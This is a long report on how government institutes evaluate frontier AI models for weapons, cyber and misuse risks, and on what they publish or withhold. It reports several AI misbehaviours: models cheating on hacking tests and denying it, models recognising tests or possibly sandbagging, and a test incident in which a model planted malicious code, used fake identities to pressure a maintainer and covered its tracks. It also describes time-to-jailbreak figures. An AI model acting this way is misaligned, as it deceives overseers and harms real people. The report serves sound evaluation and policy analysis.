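These studies have few agreed rules, and NIST is now trying to supply some. On 24 November 2026 it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, an initial public draft on uplift from AI, numbered SP 2400-801. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, and NIST may still change it.

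Researchers have proposed guidelines of their own. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, borrow from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They start from a standard list of four kinds of validity, and each corresponds to a way in which an uplift study can mislead:

- **Statistical conclusion validity:** whether the numbers justify the conclusion. With four successes in one group and five in the other, they justify very little about small effects.
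- **Internal validity:** whether the model caused the difference. People in the internet group might secretly use a chatbot, for instance.
- **Construct validity:** whether the task represents the ability of interest. A harmless stand-in may be easier or harder than the real thing.
- **External validity:** whether the result applies to other people, places and models. Volunteers in a supervised laboratory may behave very differently from people with harmful aims.

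Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, on transparency and whether others can repeat and verify the work. It is the hardest to satisfy for weapons-related tests, because a full description of the task might be dangerous. An institute can let a few outside specialists inspect the material in confidence, but other readers then have to trust the specialists.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methodological difficulties of uplift studies and possible solutions. For government testers, one difficulty is speed. A trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Such a trial also rarely fits into the time before a release, so testers at that stage will usually have to rely on question sets and written tasks, perhaps using an older uplift study to interpret the scores.

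The comparison group is changing too. Search engines now often put AI-written answers above their ordinary results, so a group with "only the internet" may have some AI assistance unless the researchers block it. Researchers can reasonably do either, but if they block it, they measure the effect of AI against a form of internet search that fewer people use, and if they allow it, they measure what the tested model adds to search that may already include AI.

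### Safeguards against biological misuse

All of these tests measure what a model knows or how much it helps. UK AISI has also tested how hard it is to make models answer harmful biological requests that their developers have trained them to refuse. In a comparison of two systems released six months apart, specialists needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the newer one's, roughly 40 times as long.

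This was a real improvement, although the specialists succeeded in both cases, as they had with every system the institute had tested by then. The institute usually found other kinds of harmful request easier to get through than biological ones, and some systems had much weaker protection than others. A model with strong biological safeguards therefore may not have equally strong chemical ones.

UK AISI warned that a model's willingness to answer may be a poor measure of risk. The answer can be wrong, or too advanced for a beginner to use.

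### Newer tests, with no human user

In 2026 the testers began to look beyond chatbots that advise people. Some specialised AI systems predict the structure of proteins or design molecules, and their developers sometimes publish only part of the method to limit misuse. On 26 October UK AISI described ReproBAIT, a test it built with SecureBio to see whether coding agents could rebuild such systems from partial information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that withholding a tool would be less useful as a protection if a general-purpose model could recreate it.

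ReproBAIT concerns a different route to harm than uplift studies do. A user might need no biological skill to ask an agent to rebuild a tool, but using the tool for anything in the physical world would still require a laboratory.

Developers publish many of their own biology tests in system cards. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out three that were new to him. In the first, OpenAI asked the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The second tested whether the model could invent methods for computational biology. In the third, the private company Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, with harmless organisms as stand-ins.

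OpenAI called its two tests exploratory, and 21 results are too few for a precise measure of skill. The simulated laboratory is faster than an experiment with people, but it leaves out contamination, broken equipment and clumsy handling, which help make real laboratory work difficult. All three tests came from OpenAI or a private contractor, so they provide no independent government finding on the model's biological abilities. By contrast, UK AISI published a detailed account of the model's hacking abilities within two weeks of the model's release.

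### Why so little is public on nuclear and radiological risks

A nuclear weapon causes a nuclear explosion, while a radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without one. Neither is on the institutes' own lists of subjects.

Secrecy law is a large part of the reason nuclear tests are harder to publish than biological ones in the United States. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified as soon as it exists, whoever produces it. A good question set needs an answer key, and one on weapon design would contain classified information. Even a published score could reveal something by confirming that a model's answers were right. Most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so they cannot check such answers. In biology, most dual-use knowledge is in the open scientific literature.

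A high score on nuclear physics would also be a poor guide to danger, because obtaining suitable material remains a major barrier to building a nuclear weapon, and a test of written knowledge does not measure whether someone could obtain it.

The Department of Energy has the relevant nuclear expertise, particularly in its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 divided AI testing accordingly. It made US AISI the main government contact for AI companies and assigned it unclassified testing for risks that included cyber, biological and chemical ones. The Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, was to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks, in both classified and unclassified settings.

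The two departments' work was never fully separate. The TRAINS Taskforce, formed the following month, brought the commerce department's testers together with the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, and its work included radiological and nuclear security. CAISI can therefore draw on nuclear specialists without employing them or holding their secrets. Energy department researchers also work on biology, as in the Los Alamos study.

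Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not by itself cancel the memorandum, which was a separate document. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, in collaboration with agencies that have relevant expertise, including in nuclear risks. The memorandum's detailed instructions are best treated as a record of policy in 2024, but its broad division of work still shows in CAISI's published focus.

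The best-known nuclear test is a joint project of the NNSA and Anthropic. They began assessing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in April 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic had already started using it on conversations with Claude.

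That percentage measures the accuracy of a safeguard. Anthropic did not publish what the NNSA learned about Claude's own nuclear knowledge. Accuracy in a test also doesn't translate directly to ordinary use, where nearly every nuclear conversation is innocent. If one such conversation in a thousand is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would flag about ten innocent conversations for every concerning one, and someone would have to review them.

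Less is known about the British arrangement. When the government renamed UK AISI in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, which has long experience of chemical and biological defence. The government's examples of weapons risks were chemical and biological, and the institute's specialist team is called Chem-Bio. Britain's nuclear weapons expertise is concentrated in the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which also belongs to the Ministry of Defence. The public record does not show whether the Establishment tests AI models, or whether Britain relies partly on American results.

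## How far a test result can support a decision about release

A decision-maker who concludes from a test that a model is safe to release has to assume that the testers had enough time, that they examined the model the public will get, and that nobody else could get more dangerous ability out of it than they did. Someone must also have decided how much dangerous ability is too much. Two more problems became prominent in 2026, when UK AISI found that models cheat on its tests and often suspect they are being tested.

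### Short tests and changing versions

UK AISI's cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days. Testers can run many attempts in parallel in that time, but few in sequence. A typical attempt on Zero Energy took the older GPT-6 Astra almost two days, so four days would allow only two in a row. Testers who found a confusing instruction or a broken tool in the first round would have only one more round in which to correct it. As models take on longer tasks, a test period of the same length allows fewer such corrections.

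When time is short, testers depend more on automated tests. The AI Security Institute has said that its light, automated tier of testing has low accuracy, and has advised against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

The model can also change after the test. By May, UK AISI had tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. This version completed the cyber range The Last Ones twice as often as the April version, and it completed Cooling Tower, which the April version had not. The samples were small, so luck may explain part of the difference, but anyone who relied on the April figures would probably have underestimated the newer version.

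Other people can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on material of their choice, and the developer has no say in the result. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI examined a safeguard that removes hazardous material from the data before a protein model is trained. The safeguard was effective, but fine-tuning might undo it. Testers of an open-weight model therefore need to consider versions that do not exist yet. AISI also asks developers for the means to fine-tune closed models, partly to see what a determined user could get them to do.

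### Why failure in a test is weak evidence

A model's success on a test is easier to interpret than its failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves the model can do at least that much. The model's score also allows statistical predictions about other tasks drawn from the same set, but how well the ability carries over to different settings is much less clear.

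When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing power. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI raised the usual limits on how much computing power an agent may use in a test. This changed the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. A trend can therefore depend on the limit that testers choose.

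Chance also affects results, especially when a model gets only ten attempts. More attempts can reduce this uncertainty, but they cannot show what a better-equipped user would achieve with the model. In 2024 the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the best performance a well-motivated person could get from a model. It had also found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is little reassurance about the others.

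A model might sandbag, which means performing below its real ability during a test. A developer or an intruder might train a model to do this, or a model might do it without anyone intending it. In 2025, AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

### No agreed line for "too dangerous"

Even a perfect measurement of ability would not settle whether to release a model. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute described how it hoped to connect test results to that decision. Analysts would map the ways a model could contribute to serious harm and identify the abilities that would remove a barrier to one of them. Before testing, they would decide which results would show that a model had those abilities and what precautions should follow. The institute called a complete set of such thresholds a "gold standard" and had begun work on it by October 2024. It saw a significant role for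 governments, as 27 countries and the European Union had recognised at a summit in Seoul that year.

Neither institute has published a set of thresholds. Companies have their own, including OpenAI's "Critical" level, but each company writes its own rules and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government uses a threshold of cyber ability to identify "covered frontier models". That threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot compare a published score with it.

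The biology results show how hard it is to choose a threshold. Models began to outscore experts on UK AISI's biology questions in early 2024. A government that had used this as its threshold would have restricted models from then on, yet Active Site's trial in the summer of 2025 found no significant benefit to novices in a real laboratory. A threshold based on novices' success in the laboratory would be closer to the actual concern, but such trials are slow and might not give a warning until long after a model's release.

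### Cheating

Success on a test shows a model's ability only if the model solved the task in the intended way. In July 2026, UK AISI reviewed five models' attempts at hacking tasks, with 475 runs for each model. It counted an action as cheating if the model used it as a shortcut to the goal and it was outside the task's scope or against the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the web for answers, others probed the testing software, and most did not admit to cheating when asked.

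These are rates of attempted cheating, so they do not show how many scores were wrong. The institute says its staff check published results by hand to make sure cheating has not affected them, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the research. Questioning the models and reading their written reasoning had each missed some cases. Careful checking therefore needs people to examine what a model did, which uses more of the limited time before a release.

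American researchers have also looked for cheating, with very different results. NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026). Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were invalid. Cheated passes made up about 15% of all attempts, which is the fairer figure to compare with NIST's. NIST's audit was earlier and probably covered older models, so the difference does not establish that either team miscounted.

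Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat, with increasingly severe warnings. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions. Cheating may also be declining for other reasons. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Testers would still need to check the logs, because a single invalid success in ten attempts can raise the measured success rate from 0% to 10%.

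### Models that suspect a test

If a model recognises a test, it may behave differently there than it would elsewhere. This is a modest problem for tests of ability, since a model that can break into a simulated network has the skill whether or not it recognises the simulation. The main exception is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Recognition is a much larger problem for alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intends, because they are meant to predict what it will do when nobody is testing it.

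UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour.

Anthropic's own tests of the model come closer to measuring an effect. Its researchers looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity and connected that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. This is a serious gap, because a model that behaves slightly more cautiously in tests calls for a different response from one that hides harmful behaviour.

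More realistic tests might help, but disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and took some measures to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### The incident of July 2026

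A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a simulation, which can do harm during the test. In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the models open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, disclosed that some models had then acted against real people and organisations.

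| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

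Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five. This rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been monitoring them live. The institute had already had a warning during the cheating research published the week before, when a model given an impossible, misconfigured task reportedly reached an internet service outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert. UK AISI strengthened its security after that episode but kept internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

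Misconfiguration also contributed to the July incident. Some instructions led the model to the false conclusion that no permitted solution existed, and none explicitly ruled out deceiving people. AISI did not consider this a full explanation, because in some runs the model went out of scope even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

Outside experts disagreed about how significant the incident was. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasised the human decisions behind it. *AI agents went rogue again* quotes her telling Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents from several developers kept choosing routes that nobody had authorised.

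Later experiments gave some support to Hobbhahn's concern. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appeared to believe that nothing was real.

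The same kind of accident has happened in private testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases.

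**Changes to procedure.** UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October. With help from the NCSC, the institute made three changes:

- Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and network controls restrict what it can reach.
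- Monitoring follows the tests as they run and can flag or block actions that go out of scope.
- Designers plan for a model that exceeds its instructions, and check that it can solve the task by the intended route.

AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), states that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI also based a new test on the incident. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

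Tighter containment may cause a test to understate how well a model would do in an actual attack. A real attacker can use the internet, but some models are tested without it, as the Astra models were on Zero Energy.

### The institutes' own claims and remedies

The institutes have been open about many of these limits. In an October 2024 document, UK AISI said the science was too new for certification and called an independent evaluation a "snapshot" of a system's abilities and weaknesses. In joint reports later that year, the UK and US institutes described their findings as preliminary and noted that more time and resources could have broadened them. The discoveries of 2026 about cheating and test awareness make that caution more justified.

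One remedy is for institutes to agree on good practice, so that they do not repeat one another's mistakes. NIST has issued draft guidance on automated tests and uplift studies. AISI reported that an international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice. Shared rules can make results easier to compare, though several institutes could still miss the same problem.

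The institutes' most direct response to small samples is better statistics. Repeated attempts at one task tend to give similar results, so 100 attempts spread over ten tasks are weaker evidence than single attempts at 100 tasks. HiBayES, a tool AISI released in 2025, accounts for this similarity. Another tool, optstop, continues a test where the results are uncertain and ends it where they are already precise, which could save time before a release. AISI has also developed a method for checking the language models that mark answers. None of these tools can correct for a bad test environment or a task that poorly represents the danger.

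Longer access would help with more of the problems, but the institutes cannot arrange it by themselves. UK AISI's idea of starting earlier on proxy models depends on developers supplying them. The four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the time for an important test could still be very short in late 2026.

### Whether the limits rule out binding decisions

Test results are a better basis for requiring stronger safeguards or delaying a release than for declaring a model safe. If a model completes a dangerous task and people have checked how it did so, the finding stands even if the model later fails the same task. A test that finds no dangerous capability is much weaker evidence, because the next user may have more time, better tools or a newer version of the model.

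This is a good argument against a law that would clear any model that passed a fixed set of tests. It is also an argument against automatically blocking a release because of one score, since the score might come from a run that involved cheating or a task that is a poor measure of real harm. But a regulator could make binding decisions without either rule. Medicines regulators act on incomplete trials, combine them with other evidence and keep watching for problems after approval. An AI regulator could similarly consider how well a model's safeguards work, who would have access to it and what had gone wrong in earlier use.

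A company legally ordered to delay a product would want to challenge the evidence, and ten attempts on a secret range might not persuade a court. The government would probably have to reveal more about its tests than it does when it only gives advice, and that would make it easier to train models to pass them.

A company that decides alone still faces this uncertainty. Developers have more time with their models and know them better, but their tests also establish only a minimum level of capability, and their models can also cheat or recognise a test. These limits are a strong reason not to rely on tests alone, whoever decides, but they do not by themselves justify leaving the decision to the developer.

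## What is published and what is withheld

People outside government can question a test result only if they know the test took place and roughly how the testers did it. UK AISI and CAISI publish some results in detail, shorten or anonymise others, and keep many private. In 2026 the US government added a classified test of models' hacking ability and unpublished rules for early access to models.

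### How testers withhold results

The mildest way to withhold information is to leave out the models' names. UK AISI did this in its May 2024 results, which refer to the five models by colour, so other researchers could not repeat the tests on the same models.

Testers can also pool results, as UK AISI did for the trend lines in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Americans do this too. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) charted American and Chinese progress using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Its method came from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here the models are the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its estimated chance of success is:

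p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The method allows comparisons between models that attempted different tasks, but it reduces each model's ability to one number. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, so a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at mathematics can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. Someone worried about hacking needs the separate cyber scores, and the evaluation gives those for only four models.

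Testers cut details that could help a reader cause harm. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two private tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests. CAISI disclosed that the cyber test had 30 requests and listed the kinds of activity they covered. It described the biology test only as a selection of sensitive queries, without giving their number or subjects. GLM-5.2 answered more of the biology questions than the American models did. The test measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.2's answers would have been useful.

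Other findings go to the developer and parts of government but not to the public. The clearest example, from outside the two institutes, is what the National Nuclear Security Administration learned about the nuclear knowledge of Anthropic's Claude models.

Finally, the testers may not announce a test at all. In May 2026, NIST mentioned CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models without giving names or results. Some unannounced tests become public later. In a July 2026 article on open-weight models, the AI Security Institute cited internal tests from 2025 alongside newer results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

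A government can also withdraw what it has published. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) covered CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about them that month without explanation. The removal did little to hide the agreements, because the press had already reported them.

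### What the American institute has published

CAISI and its predecessor, US AISI, have published at least eight assessments of named models. NIST lists them alongside the centre's guidance and announcements, so a minor one is easy to miss.

| Published | Model | Developer | Country | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | US | Yes |
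| 18 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | US | Yes |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | China | No |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China | No |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | No, but results came out before the planned release of the weights |
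| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | No |

The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 were joint work with UK AISI. The reports on the two pre-release tests came out four weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about two weeks after OpenAI released o1. All eight reports came out after the models they covered were in use, too late to give the public advance warning.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026 but had published only five of the eight reports, or at most one report for every eight evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credited the centre with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations", but that figure includes evaluations for which CAISI had published no report.

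The true proportion depends on what NIST counts as an evaluation. The five reports covered seven models, because one dealt with three DeepSeek models. The two DeepSeek reports also included results for seven American models that CAISI used for comparison. If NIST counted each of these 14 as an evaluation, about a third of the total had some public result. The public record is far from complete by either count, and NIST has not published a list that would show which count is correct.

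**Chinese and American models.** Six of the eight reports are about Chinese models. The last report devoted to an American model dates from December 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. This is partly due to policy. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Donald Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China.

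How the government gets access to a model probably also affects what it publishes. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran the model on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. An American company that gives the government access to an unreleased model can ask for confidentiality in return.

The reports on Chinese models are partly about economic competition. In the first, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on cost and popularity as well as security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its release to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." In the next, CAISI measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, and noted that people had downloaded it only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 in the month after release. These are legitimate subjects for a commerce department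 but have little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

American models appear in these reports as comparisons, sometimes by name. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks: 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The main text of the Kimi K3 report, by UK AISI and CAISI, instead gives one average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" on the cyber range. Readers can learn something about American models from such figures, but CAISI chose the comparisons to show how far behind the Chinese models were. A report on an American model would also need to examine that model's weaknesses.

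UK AISI has published more about American models. Its 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview and the two Astra models named the models and described the tests at length, which makes it harder to argue that public reporting on American models is impractical.

### The reported order to stop publishing

The claim that the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing first appeared in Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, published by The Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the Journal that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to "pause" public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. CAISI would continue to test models and share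 its work within government.

The sources linked the instruction to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction.

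Later accounts simplified the story. A letter of 26 June from Senator Budd's office (2026) referred to reports that CAISI had to "cease" publication, and Transformer later stated without qualification that the administration had stopped the centre's assessment reports. Ted Budd, a Republican, addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy. He accepted that frontier models raise serious security concerns but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He cited the Journal's article as his evidence for the instruction.

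CAISI's later publications rule out a complete and lasting ban. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. The Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July. Both came out before the government finished the framework that the executive order called for, so if there was a pause, it either ended early or had exceptions. The third report, on GLM-5.3, came out on 17 September, according to the Anthropic article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

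All three reports were about Chinese models. The instruction may have applied only to American ones, but the reports are poor evidence of that, because CAISI had also published no report devoted to an American model in the nearly 18 months before the instruction. The administration also did not suppress every sensitive result about American models. The July report included scores for versions of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that had some safeguards switched off and that the public could not use.

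The claim returned in the autumn, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that the centre lacked a permanent leader and "has stopped publishing its research". The GLM-5.3 report was then seven weeks old. That gap is weak evidence that publication had stopped, since almost five months had passed between the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST published its draft guidance on uplift on 24 November, so the centre was still publishing some of its work, though guidance on how to run a test does not replace test results.

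It is becoming less clear who decides what CAISI publishes. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to co-manage the centre, and that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If these accounts are right, some of the people with influence over publication also have a political interest in the results.

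### The classified benchmark

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before the Journal's story. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the strongest models.

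The benchmarking process must include a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios and others. NIST's director is consulted on setting up the arrangements, but the order does not mention CAISI. This supports the complaint that the work had moved elsewhere, although the order does not prevent the NSA from using CAISI's staff or tests.

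Agencies are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd understood the order to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate. The more natural reading is that the director decides which models are covered. The sentence about the director refers to "such a determination", and the only thing officials are to "determine" in that paragraph is the threshold for covered models. Under either reading, the order gives outside researchers no right to see an assessment.

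The benchmark covers only cyber ability. The order does not set up an equivalent process for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so the existing testing arrangements still matter for those.

### The framework of August 2026

Under the order, the framework lets a developer take three steps:

- The developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
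- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, government access can begin up to 30 days before the trusted partners receive the model, though news reports usually describe it as 30 days before release. The government might therefore get the model more than 30 days before the public does. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and software firms on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this part of it to create a licensing requirement.

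The order also provides for confidentiality, nondisclosure and protection of intellectual property when a developer hands over a model. These terms mainly protect the company, but they could also limit what testers may publish.

The White House finished the framework in August and had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish the document and would give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The order required officials to keep the benchmark classified but did not require them to keep the framework private.

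Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on people briefed on White House meetings with industry. By their account, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, which would involve officials from several offices, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Companies were also advised to submit models as close as possible to the release version, which would make the results more relevant to the public product but leave less time to fix problems.

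The reported definition is looser than the order's, which is based on a measured threshold of hacking ability. The two could be consistent if the NSA uses its test to decide what counts as a national-security risk, but outsiders cannot confirm that.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, yet the framework reportedly excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. The practical case for excluding them is that Chinese developers of open-weight models are unlikely to join an American review, and the government cannot recall a model that anyone can download. But an American company may also release a powerful open-weight model, and a review before release would be the last chance to find a problem while the company could still act on it.

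If the accounts are accurate, the US government now publishes its test results for Chinese open-weight models, which it tests after release, but mostly withholds those for American closed models, which it tests before release.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents, and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The order therefore remains the main official source, and the rest of what is known comes from people who spoke anonymously.

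### The case for secrecy

Some results could help an attacker. The answers to a set of questions on weapons, or a full account of how a model broke into a network, could serve as instructions. Even a score alone can help an attacker choose a model. CAISI took that risk when it disclosed that GLM-5.2 never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building exploits. Fasano and colleagues likewise reported that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains from such a comparison.

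This is a strong reason to withhold questions, answers and methods of attack, but a much weaker one to withhold every conclusion. Attackers can test an open-weight model themselves, while a company that relies on it may not know that the model's safeguards are weak. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because even a test score may reveal a secret.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Testers may see an unreleased model, a version without its usual safeguards or a company's internal results, and a competitor could learn from any of them. A company might reasonably want to keep its plans secret until launch. After launch, trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold test scores, since customers and competitors can run many tests themselves. It is still a good reason to withhold details of how the company built the model.

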